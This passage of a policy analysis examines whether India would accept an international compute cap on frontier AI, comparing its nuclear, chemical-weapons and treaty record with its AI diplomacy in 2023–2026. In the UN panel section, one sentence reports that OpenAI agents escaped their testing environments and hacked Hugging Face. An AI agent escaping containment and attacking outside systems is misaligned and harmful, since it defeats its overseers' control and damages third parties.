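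In *India's Nuclear Bomb*, Perkovich (2001) gives more weight than Kennedy does to domestic causes, including nuclear scientists' ambitions and the wish for great-power status. A review of the book, Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the main influences on India's policy had been present since its nuclear programme began. Status alone therefore does not easily explain the timing of the tests. The loss of Soviet support and the deadline that the CTBT seemed to impose better explain why India acted in the 1990s.

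The United States responded by stopping most aid and military sales, opposing World Bank loans and restricting exports to about 200 Indian organisations. India borrowed over $4 billion from Indians abroad, and its economy kept growing at about 6 per cent a year. Washington lifted most of the sanctions in September 2001.

India announced a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing and has kept it since. Jaswant Singh wrote that India already met the CTBT's basic obligation and was willing to move towards a formal commitment. In *Indian Statement on the NPT* (2000), Singh, then foreign minister, told Parliament that India was staying away from the NPT review conference but remained committed to non-proliferation. India might take a similar position on AI, promising not to exceed a compute cap while refusing to sign the treaty that sets it.

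### How India obtained nuclear trade without joining

Diplomacy after the tests helped make a settlement possible. Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, held a long series of talks with Jaswant Singh. In a book excerpt from Brookings (2016), Talbott attributes the tests to old differences over the rules. The talks did not persuade India to sign the CTBT, but they improved relations between the two governments.

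In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced an agreement. The United States would try to open civil nuclear trade to India by changing its own law and persuading the other suppliers. India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, tighten its export controls and support talks on a treaty to end the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons.

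India's 2006 separation plan placed 14 of the 22 power reactors that India had built or was building on the civil list. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did the plants that make material for weapons. India also kept the right to decide whether any future reactor was civil or military.

In December 2006, Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear plants. The exemption would end if India tested another nuclear device. The two governments agreed on the terms of their cooperation in 2007.

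The deal nearly failed in India. The communist parties on which Manmohan Singh's government depended withdrew their support in July 2008 because they thought the deal would tie India too closely to the United States. The government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. On 1 August the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for India's civil nuclear plants.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decides by consensus, so any one of its 45 members could have blocked the waiver, the last international step. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until India publicly repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. On 6 September 2008 the group waived its export rule for India, allowing members to sell to India's safeguarded plants. The US Congress approved the American agreement with India a few weeks later.

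India therefore gained access to civil nuclear trade without joining the NPT, giving up its weapons or accepting a legal ban on testing. Critics objected that imported fuel for civil reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that other countries would learn from the waiver that they could wait out the rules. Supporters replied that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before, and that three decades of isolation had not led India to disarm.

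The rewards were smaller than in most news coverage. India gained uranium from Kazakhstan, Canada and other countries, which let its existing reactors run at much higher output. But by 2026 no American or French reactor had started up in India, largely because a 2010 law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. China has also blocked India's application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016.

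### Where a compute cap resembles the nuclear treaties

A compute cap could repeat the feature of the NPT that India resented most. The United States and China already have models trained with far more compute than any low cap would allow, and India does not. If the agreement let licensed companies in those countries keep training while inspectors kept newcomers out, Indian diplomats could make nearly the same arguments they made in 1968.

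MIRI's draft agreement is fairer than the NPT because its ban on large training runs would also bind the United States and China. That makes it more like the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban tests by every country. But India refused the CTBT too, because the established nuclear powers would have kept what they had gained from past tests. The United States and China would similarly keep the advantage of their existing AI models under the draft. They would also have vetoes, a formal inequality like that of the permanent members in the UN Security Council.

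India also learned from its 2008 settlement that holding out can work, because it received much of what it wanted on better terms than the NPT offered. Officials who remember that settlement may expect an AI coalition to eventually make India a special offer.

That expectation could be mistaken. India waited 34 years from its first test to the waiver, and a delay of even three years would set India back badly in AI if the frontier kept moving. The settlement also came about in large part because the Bush administration wanted a strong India to balance China. An American government could want the same in an AI dispute, but China would have a say in any exception if it helped to lead the agreement. China let the 2008 waiver through but has opposed India in the NSG since.

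However, India could get an exemption from AI restrictions faster than it got its nuclear waiver. The waiver needed the approval of 45 governments, while the US government alone might be able to restore the supply of American chips.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between India's bomb program and frontier AI is what outsiders can withhold. India mined its own uranium and separated its own plutonium. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, and the Canadian reactor could produce enough for one or two a year. But all the chips for a frontier training run would have to come from abroad. They would also be outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium keeps for thousands.

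India's nuclear independence began with imports, however. It obtained the reactor and heavy water before the suppliers tightened their rules, and the suppliers could not take them back. AI chips that reached India before an agreement would give it a similar but temporary head start. India also relied on imports to build PARAM, getting round the American refusal by buying processors from a British company. It would have no such seller if every chipmaking state belonged to the agreement.

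Trailing the leaders is also a much greater disadvantage in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country with a few dozen nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands, because even a few explosions would be a catastrophe. A model well behind the frontier offers no comparable protection against an attacker with a better one.

The bomb was also a response to a specific threat. Between 1962 and 1968, India fought wars with China and Pakistan, and China tested a hydrogen bomb. China's lead in AI worries Indian generals, but no country has used AI to threaten India as a nuclear power can. A serious AI-enabled attack on India's banks or power grid would make the two threats more alike.

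### How much one case can prove

India had several reasons to refuse the NPT, so the refusal alone doesn't show which mattered most. Those reasons lead to different predictions about how India would respond to an international agreement on AI.

| Main reason for refusing the NPT | Emphasised by | What it suggests about a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| China's bomb, without a reliable guarantee against it | Kennedy | India might join if China were bound too and members promised India protection |
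| Unequal duties | Haksar, Jaswant Singh | India might join if the leaders gave up as much as it did and it had a real say |
| Keeping the option of a bomb | IDSA | India would refuse almost any cap, but might not exceed it for years |
| Status and domestic politics | Perkovich | The answer would depend on the government and the public mood |

A rough calculation shows how little the case settles. Suppose someone begins with even odds that India has a lasting habit of refusing unequal security treaties. A country with that habit might have had a 90 per cent chance of refusing the NPT. But a country without the habit, facing a hostile nuclear neighbour and no ally, might still have had a 60 per cent chance. The refusal would then raise the probability of the habit from 50 per cent to:

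0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

The inputs are guesses, but as long as the threat from China explains India's refusal almost as well as a general habit of rejecting treaties does, the refusal is only modest evidence of such a habit. India's refusal of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adds less evidence than an independent case would, because the same weapons programme was at stake.

Argentina's and Brazil's choices suggest that objections to an unequal treaty can fade. Like India, both rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and both had secret nuclear programmes. Their civilian governments then ended the rivalry between them and accepted mutual inspections. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, although it still set different rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states. India's rivalries with China and Pakistan continued, and it kept refusing to join.

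India has rarely tested nuclear weapons despite refusing the NPT. It stayed outside the treaty for six years before its first test, waited 24 years for the next, and has now gone 28 years without another, under a promise that no treaty enforces. During those pauses, India had the material to test and chose not to. If it refused an AI agreement, it could similarly keep the right to train large models for years without using it, particularly if using it meant losing its supply of chips.

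## Does India usually stay out of treaties?

India does not usually stay out of treaties. It belongs to most major arms-control treaties outside the nuclear field, and it destroyed its entire declared stock of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It tends to refuse agreements that would weaken it against China or Pakistan, and this tendency explains its record better than the doctrine of strategic autonomy does.

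### Where strategic autonomy comes from

*India's Strategic Autonomy* (Saran 2026) defines strategic autonomy as a state's capacity to take "relatively autonomous decisions" on matters of vital interest. Saran, who was the senior official in India's foreign ministry from 2004 to 2006, stresses the word "relatively" because a country that treated every interest as vital could not negotiate at all.

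During the Cold War, Indian governments called their policy non-alignment, meaning India would join neither the American nor the Soviet alliance. In practice they leaned towards Moscow. Mohan (2026) recalls in *India's Strategic Autonomy and the Politics of Distance from the West* that India condemned the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956 but equivocated when Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary in the same weeks. In 1971 India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union that Mohan considers an alignment in substance.

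Saran says he first used the new term around the end of 2005, while India was negotiating its nuclear deal with the United States. He was telling visiting American analysts that closer ties would not limit India's other choices. Mohan thinks the phrase was really for critics at home, where many officials and politicians distrusted Washington.

India now deals openly with rival powers. It belongs to Pax Silica and to the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. It also belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, in which China and Russia are leading members. Russia at one stage supplied close to two-fifths of India's imported oil, according to Akbaruddin's *India's Freedom to Engage* (2026). In October 2025, ANI reported, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that India's interest lay in "maintaining my freedom of choice". A year later he told an audience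 in New York that the United States was now managing many international relationships at once, as India had long done, according to IANS's *By juggling multitude of international relations, US is doing what India has* (2026).

### What the doctrine forbids and permits

Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, lists three things India should refuse to do: compromise on its territory, give outsiders a veto over its core economic and digital choices, and join coercive arrangements that harm developing countries. MIRI's draft treaty would require India to do the second, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve mid-sized training runs in India. It might also require the third, since members would deny chips to countries that stayed out.

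But the doctrine allows binding promises and foreign inspectors. In the nuclear deal, Saran writes, India would not accept any limit on its arsenal but did accept safeguards on its civil reactors. The doctrine doesn't settle whether frontier training is more like the arsenal or the reactors. An Indian government that saw it as vital to security would reject a compute cap, while one that saw it as mainly commercial could accept inspections.

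Mohan goes further and argues that Indians invoke strategic autonomy only against the United States and the West. Critics used it to delay India's basic defence agreements with the United States for years, yet they rarely raise the same objection to Russian weapons or to BRICS. Saran would disagree, and cites India's refusal to accept a Chinese-dominated order in Asia as a clear example of strategic autonomy. If Mohan is even partly right, an AI agreement sponsored by the United States would meet more opposition in India than the same text from the UN.

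### India's record

The table covers 13 well-known agreements outside the NPT and the comprehensive test ban.

| Agreement | India's decision | What members accept |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Joined 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Signed 1967, ratified 1982 | No nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Ratified 1974 | No biological weapons, but no routine inspections |
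| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Ratified 1996 | Destruction of stocks, with inspections |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Ratified 2016 | A climate target that each country sets for itself |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Joined 2016 | Controls on missile exports |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1995) | Joined 2017 | Controls on exports of arms and related technology |
| Australia Group (1985) | Joined 2018 | Controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons |
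| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Not joined | No anti-personnel mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Not joined | No cluster bombs or shells |
| Rome Statute (1998) | Not joined | Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court |
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Not joined | Common cybercrime laws and shared evidence |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, RCEP (2020) | Left the talks in 2019 | Lower tariffs among 15 Asia-Pacific economies |

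The three export-control groups are not treaties. Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues describe them in *The export control regimes* as politically binding agreements that work by consensus and that governments enforce through their own laws.

India gave different reasons for each refusal. It says it needs mines along its borders with Pakistan and China, and it laid large numbers of them during a military standoff with Pakistan in 2001–02. It has joined a weaker protocol that restricts mines without banning them. Its armed forces also keep cluster munitions. India abstained on the Rome Statute in 1998. It objected that the UN Security Council could refer cases to the court or delay them, and that the text did not outlaw nuclear weapons. It also worried about foreign judges examining its conduct in internal conflicts such as Kashmir. The Council of Europe drafted the Budapest Convention without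 India, which dislikes a clause that lets foreign police obtain some data without asking the government. India left RCEP mainly because it feared a surge in Chinese imports.

### How India gave up its chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that India will accept strict limits and foreign inspectors. It bans chemical weapons for all members equally. Members had to declare their stocks and any production site they had operated since 1946 within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them. They then had ten years to destroy the weapons while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Companies that make certain dangerous chemicals must also admit inspectors.

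India at first hid its chemical weapons, denying that it had any in 1988, in 1989 and again at the signing ceremony in January 1993, according to FAS. In August 1992 it had signed an agreement with Pakistan for "the complete prohibition of chemical weapons", which NTI's *India-Pakistan Agreement on Chemical Weapons* summarises. India declared a stockpile in June 1997. According to IDSA's *India and its Obligations*, it held 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, and less than 2 per cent of this was in artillery shells.

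India's unverified statements had therefore been unreliable. The duty to declare its stocks, followed by inspections, probably changed India's decision, because the harm from being caught hiding mustard gas would have far outweighed the benefit of keeping it.

Once it had declared its chemical weapons, India destroyed them faster than most countries did. In 2005 it was the only one of six declared possessors that had met its deadlines. It later needed a two-year extension, to April 2009, and finished that March. IDSA's *India Finishes Destruction of its CW Arsenal* lists it as the third country to finish, after South Korea and Albania. Chellaney's *Chemical Weapons* (2009) criticised the haste, noting that American officials did not expect to finish before 2021, although their final deadline was 2012. India met its obligations without waiting for the United States, which finished in 2023.

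India also opened its chemical industry to inspection. According to an early count by NTI, an American nonprofit, India declared three weapons-production sites, two storage sites and 54 industrial facilities. An Indian law passed in 2000 makes it an offence to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection, according to NACWC, the national authority that carries out the treaty. In March 2026 India's ambassador to the OPCW asked members not to weaken inspections and to return to 241 industrial inspections a year in 2027 (Tuhin, 2026, *National Statement of India at the 111th Session of the OPCW Executive*).

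The Indian law has two exceptions, however. Section 4 lets the government deny an inspection of a weapons-production site on grounds of national security or economic interest, according to the text NACWC publishes. Another clause forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad (Tilak Marg, *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, 2000). Patel warns in *The state practice of India and the development of international law* (2015) that the first exception could put India in breach of the treaty. The United States wrote similar exceptions into its own law in 1998.

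India has been warier of surprise visits. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, and the suspected state may not refuse. No member has ever used this power, and Patel reports that India has firmly opposed using it, often alongside China, Iran and Pakistan. India has admitted inspectors to sites it declared, but nobody has tested whether it would let them into an undeclared military site. Inspectors looking for a secret data centre would need access to undeclared sites.

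Several conditions made the treaty attractive to India. China and Pakistan both ratified it in 1997, so India's rivals gave up the same weapons. India also had a nuclear option, which made mustard gas easy to give up. Staying outside would have hurt its large chemical industry, because members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. India had helped negotiate the text and was the first to chair the OPCW's Executive Council, whose 41 seats partly reflect the size of each country's chemical industry. In a statement to the OPCW, India (2022) called the treaty "unique and non-discriminatory".

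### What separates the two lists

Five explanations seem plausible. The next table counts how often each would have led someone to guess India's decision correctly.

| India joins if... | Correct guesses out of 13 | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties are equal | 5 | Paris, the three export-control groups, mines, cluster munitions, Budapest, RCEP |
| Its defences against China and Pakistan do not suffer | 11 | Budapest, RCEP |
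| It gains technology or trade | 8 | Partial test ban, outer space, biological weapons, Paris, RCEP |
| Inspections and other outside checks are light | 9 | Chemical weapons, mines, cluster munitions, RCEP |
| It helped to write the rules | 7 | Partial test ban, the three export-control groups, Rome, RCEP |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. The Rome Statute counts here as unequal because of the Security Council's powers, and as a risk to India's defences because Indian soldiers in Kashmir could face prosecution. The export-control groups count as unequal because members restrict sales to outsiders. A guess that India always joins would be right in eight of the 13 cases, and only the defence explanation does much better than that.

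Whether a treaty imposes equal duties is the worst predictor of whether India will join, although Indian officials mention equal duties most. The bans on mines and cluster munitions apply equally to all members, and India refused both. It accepted the Paris Agreement, which requires less of developing countries than of rich ones. India evidently objects to unequal rules mainly when they put it at a disadvantage, which is consistent with IDSA's reading of the NPT archives.

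Defence can also explain why India joined the 1963 test ban but refused the comprehensive test ban of 1996, even though both would have let the established nuclear powers keep what they had learned from earlier tests. The 1963 ban still allowed underground tests, such as the one India carried out in 1974, while the 1996 ban would have prohibited them. The Outer Space Treaty likewise did not stop India from destroying one of its own satellites with a missile in 2019. Adding the NPT and the comprehensive test ban would bring the score to 13 out of 15.

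RCEP would also fit the explanation if dependence on Chinese goods counted as a security risk, but an explanation broad enough to cover tariffs on milk and steel is hard to prove wrong.

Access to technology matters most for the export-control groups. Patel recounts that India had long opposed the Australia Group, which developing countries had expected to disappear once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. India still joined in January 2018 and agreed to apply the group's guidelines and control lists (Australia Group 2018). Bauer and colleagues connect India's applications to the export-control groups with its wish to enter the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and add that China's absence from the three it joined may have made admission easier. Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime also let India and Russia extend the range of BrahMos, a cruise missile they build together.

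Light checks explain India's membership less well than the score suggests, because India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is the most intrusive agreement in the sample and the one most like a compute cap. Helping to draft an agreement also doesn't guarantee that India will join it. India negotiated RCEP for seven years before leaving. It also helped negotiate a UN cybercrime convention that was meant to be more inclusive than the Budapest Convention, but did not sign it when it opened for signature in October 2025.

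The thirteen cases are a small sample, were not chosen at random, and are not all independent. India joined the three export-control groups through a single campaign, and it refused the bans on mines and cluster munitions for much the same reasons. A different list would give different scores, since India belongs to the World Trade Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but has stayed out of the Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

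India may also stop cooperating with a treaty after joining it. In April 2025, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, India suspended its participation in the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided rivers between India and Pakistan since 1960.

### What the pattern predicts for AI

India would be most likely to join a compute cap that bound China equally, gave India a seat on the governing body and kept members supplied with chips. Such a cap would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that China destroyed its chemical weapons capability under that treaty and would keep its existing models under the cap.

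India would find a high cap easier to accept than a low one, because a high cap would not restrict its planned models, much as the 1963 test ban left it free to test underground.

India would probably refuse an agreement that favoured the existing leaders, as the NPT did, or one that left China out. It would also resist a ban on AI weapons that its army considered useful on the border, regardless of the inspection terms.

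India might respond differently to a suppliers' club whose members agreed only on which countries could buy advanced chips. It might call the club a cartel while outside and apply to join later. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime 29 years after the regime was founded, the Wassenaar Arrangement after 22 years and the Australia Group after 33. It joined Pax Silica after about two months, which suggests that India now moves much faster when it is invited early and the commitments are loose.

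## What has India signed and said on AI, and what terms does it ask for?

India has signed most of the broad declarations on civilian AI but almost none of those on military AI. It also did not sign two declarations on controlling frontier models in autumn 2026. All of these declarations were voluntary, so they cannot show whether India would accept a binding treaty. Its officials' speeches are more informative because the officials consistently ask for a say for developing countries, access to models and computing, room to develop, and national control of AI policy. A high compute cap could satisfy most of these requests, but MIRI's draft treaty would conflict with several.

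### The AI summits, 2023–2026

India signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The other signatories were the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States and China. They all acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. They also accepted that each country's rules might differ with its circumstances, so India gave up no control by signing.

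At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union issued a leaders' declaration without India. The next day, India joined a larger group in issuing a ministerial statement. The ministers agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that could help someone make biological weapons or that could evade human oversight.

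This is the closest India has come to endorsing a limit on frontier AI, but it falls short of a compute cap. The thresholds concerned a model's capabilities rather than the compute used to train it, and the ministers did not promise to stop anyone from crossing them.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris AI summit of February 2025 with President Emmanuel Macron. About 60 countries, including India and China, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Modi called for common standards, but argued that governance also meant giving everyone access to AI, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money were scarcest.

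India then hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi and could put its own priorities first. The declaration covers subjects including access to AI resources, skills, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems, and contains a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI. By the end of the summit, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. It sets no limit on training, but the American delegation had rejected any global governance of AI, so India could not have secured American endorsement for a much stronger text.

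### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Neither body can bind a state. India did not block them, but that is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because governments often let a resolution pass when it places no burden on them.

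Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who led the committee that drafted India's AI guidelines, is a member of the panel. He serves in a personal capacity and cannot commit the government. The panel studies loss of control. In September 2026 it published details of how OpenAI agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

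At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, argued that the UN was the right place to build consensus. He wanted AI governance to preserve human oversight and prevent misuse. But he said developing countries had to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take part meaningfully, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). If India refused to agree to a compute cap until those gaps were closed, negotiations could be delayed for years. More likely, it would ask for chips and money as part of the deal.

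### Military AI

India has been much less willing to sign declarations on military AI. The main series of meetings on the subject is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

| Text | Support | India's action |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the US and China | Did not endorse |
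| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 countries | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | Voted against |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries, without China | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | Abstained |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 countries, without the US or China | Did not endorse |

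The 2023 resolution was mild, mainly asking the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Only Belarus, Mali and Russia joined India in voting against it. India wanted to leave the subject to an expert group in Geneva that works under a treaty on conventional weapons. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the group in 2017 and 2018. The group decides by consensus, so India can block any result it dislikes. India has also argued that a binding treaty on these weapons would be premature.

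India accepts some of the principles in the texts it avoided. In October 2024 its armed forces published their own framework for trustworthy AI, covering reliability, safety and transparency. At a Security Council debate in November 2026, India said that human judgement must remain central to the use of AI in conflict, according to webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026). India seems to object to outside rules for its forces, which fits its record on mines and cluster munitions.

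These refusals concern how armies use AI. A compute cap would limit training and could leave most military uses unrestricted, but India would probably resist inspections of its defence computing. Negotiators might avoid much of this problem by limiting inspections to sites with enough computing power to exceed the cap.

### June to September 2026

On 17 June, five days after the United States ordered Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from foreigners, Modi told leaders at the G7 summit in France that "all democratic countries should have access" to AI models that could protect their critical systems. He also proposed safe-by-design systems, cooperation against deepfakes and fraud, a share of the benefits for the Global South, and common standards and testing for deployment, according to IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026).

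India's call for common standards shows that it wants countries to write some of their rules together. But deployment standards apply when a developer puts a model into use, while a compute cap would apply months earlier and would also cover models that the developer never intended to release.

India hosted the BRICS summit in September. The summit's declaration, which is also named after New Delhi, calls for "democratic access to AI resources", according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). "Democratic" here evidently means widely shared, whereas at the G7 Modi asked for access for democracies. India can make both requests in different forums, but an agreement that China helped to lead could hardly reserve the best models for democracies.

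India was not a signatory when Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. The launch list has 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Call does not propose a compute cap.

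India may have been absent because it disliked the proposed institution, wanted the Call to include more about access to AI, or had not decided. The United States, China, France, Britain and Japan were also absent. Loyalty to BRICS or the Global South is a poor explanation, since South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya all signed. The Call remained open for other leaders to endorse.

India was willing to sign other documents around that time. It backed a declaration on UN reform (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026), and its foreign minister, Jaishankar, signed the UN cybercrime convention (Open Magazine, *AI Can Protect Ships—and Target Them*, 2026). India had held back from that convention for eleven months, so a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean a refusal.

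Jaishankar chaired a meeting of Global South countries on 22 September and warned them that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). India urged them to use their existing platforms to make their concerns heard, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026).

In his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September, Jaishankar went further and defended each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models", in line with its own goals. Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) adds that he did not want countries to have to follow a single path. The speech is the clearest official statement against outside control of India's AI, though he did not mention the size of models.

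Other governments addressed limits on AI more directly in the same week. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Pakistan took seriously the proposals to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), Germany wanted common safety requirements for the most capable models. In the reported remarks, Jaishankar neither supported nor opposed slowing frontier AI.

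The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. India had no seat on the Council and does not appear to have spoken. That is weak evidence of its position, because France called the meeting as a briefing, where normally only members and invited guests speak. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so the United States is also an obstacle to a treaty, and a larger one than India.

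India wants a UN Security Council seat for 2028–29 and has made AI a campaign priority, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UNSC Election 2028-29* (2026). It will need votes from two-thirds of the countries voting in the General Assembly, many of them in the Global South. That gives India a reason to speak up for developing countries and to avoid being seen to block a popular agreement.

### November 2026

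Macron's next initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. India was not among the signatories, although Modi had co-chaired Macron's summit the year before. India does not appear to have given a reason or signed since.

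The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to keep a way to shut down models, even during training. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance, so India had little reason to see a threat to its sovereignty. But the text contained almost nothing for India on chips, computing or access to models.

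Germany and Singapore had signed the Call for Control but were missing from the Paris list, while France, Britain and Japan were on the Paris list but had not signed the Call. Germany's absence from the Paris list does not show that it opposes safety rules for frontier AI. A government can miss a declaration because it did not attend the meeting, objected to one sentence or preferred a different forum.

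Six days after the Paris Call, India signed the San Francisco Declaration with other members of Pax Silica, a group it values for access to American technology. The contrast suggests India signs more readily when it expects something in return, though two declarations are weak evidence.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools resemble what India has asked for abroad and built at home through the IndiaAI Mission.

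India does not appear to have answered Guterres by early December, but that is not a refusal, since less than two weeks had passed and nobody has drafted the framework. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, spoke at the Security Council the day after Guterres's appeal, but in a debate about emerging technology in conflict. India asked for human oversight, respect for international law and respect for national sovereignty, according to News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026). IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026) reports that it also warned about terrorists using new technology.

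The next chances for a clearer answer are the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and a summit in Geneva that June. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to maintain the one-year deadline.

### Rules at home

India's domestic policy matches its diplomacy. MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI, but conclude that existing laws can deal with most harms and that India does not need a separate AI law yet. They recommend voluntary measures, a database of AI incidents and a group of senior officials to coordinate policy.

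In March 2024 MeitY tried a stricter approach, telling companies to get its permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. That episode suggests that a licensing system for large training runs would be politically difficult, though such a system would affect far fewer companies.

India does impose binding rules against harms that voters can see. In February 2026 it required online platforms to label realistic AI-generated content and gave them as little as three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. Frontier training has not yet caused similar public concern in India, though a serious AI attack on the country's banks could quickly change that.

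The government also announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It works through universities and other partners rather than a central laboratory, and related projects under the IndiaAI Mission cover deepfakes, bias and ways to make a model forget data. Enforcing a compute cap would require people who can audit data centres and the legal power to enter them, and the institute has no such power. India was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, so it has had less practice at joint testing than Britain or Japan.

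### Which terms fit a binding limit

India's four requests would fare very differently under MIRI's draft than under a cap a hundred times higher. The table assumes that national regulators would enforce the higher cap and international inspectors would check their work.

| What India asks for | MIRI's draft treaty | A cap of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A say for developing countries | Conflicts: the US and China have vetoes, and India has no initial seat on the Executive Council | Fits if they have seats and votes |
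| Access to models and computing | Partly fits: India could run existing models on monitored chips | Fits if members promise supplies |
| Room to develop | Conflicts: the ban begins at about 1.35 times the compute of Sarvam 105B | Fits for now: the cap is about 135 times that compute |
| National control of AI policy | Conflicts: American and Chinese inspectors approve mid-sized runs | Partly fits: India enforces, but cannot raise the limit alone |

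The higher cap would let Indian developers increase their training compute by a factor of 135, but they would use up that room in about three years if they grew fivefold a year, as the frontier has done. India would therefore probably want a scheduled review of the cap, and developing countries might ask for a higher limit than the leaders. That exemption would be harmless while those countries were far behind, but it would eventually allow the training that the agreement was meant to prevent.

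National control is the hardest request to satisfy. Taken literally, a right for every country to develop its own models in line with its own goals rules out any binding cap. But Jaishankar may have meant only that India must be free to have its own models, which the higher cap would allow. India already combines national control with foreign inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

India's insistence on the UN could also delay a deal. The General Assembly can recommend a framework by majority vote, but it cannot force a state to join a treaty. If 193 governments sought consensus, many of them would have a chance to weaken the treaty. A smaller group could negotiate faster and bring the result to the UN afterwards. India would be more likely to accept this if it had helped write the text.

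India's public terms are also bargaining positions. Its objections to the NPT were partly tactical, so members of an AI agreement should test which requests it would trade away. Guaranteed chips and model access might matter more to India than a vote on the governing body.

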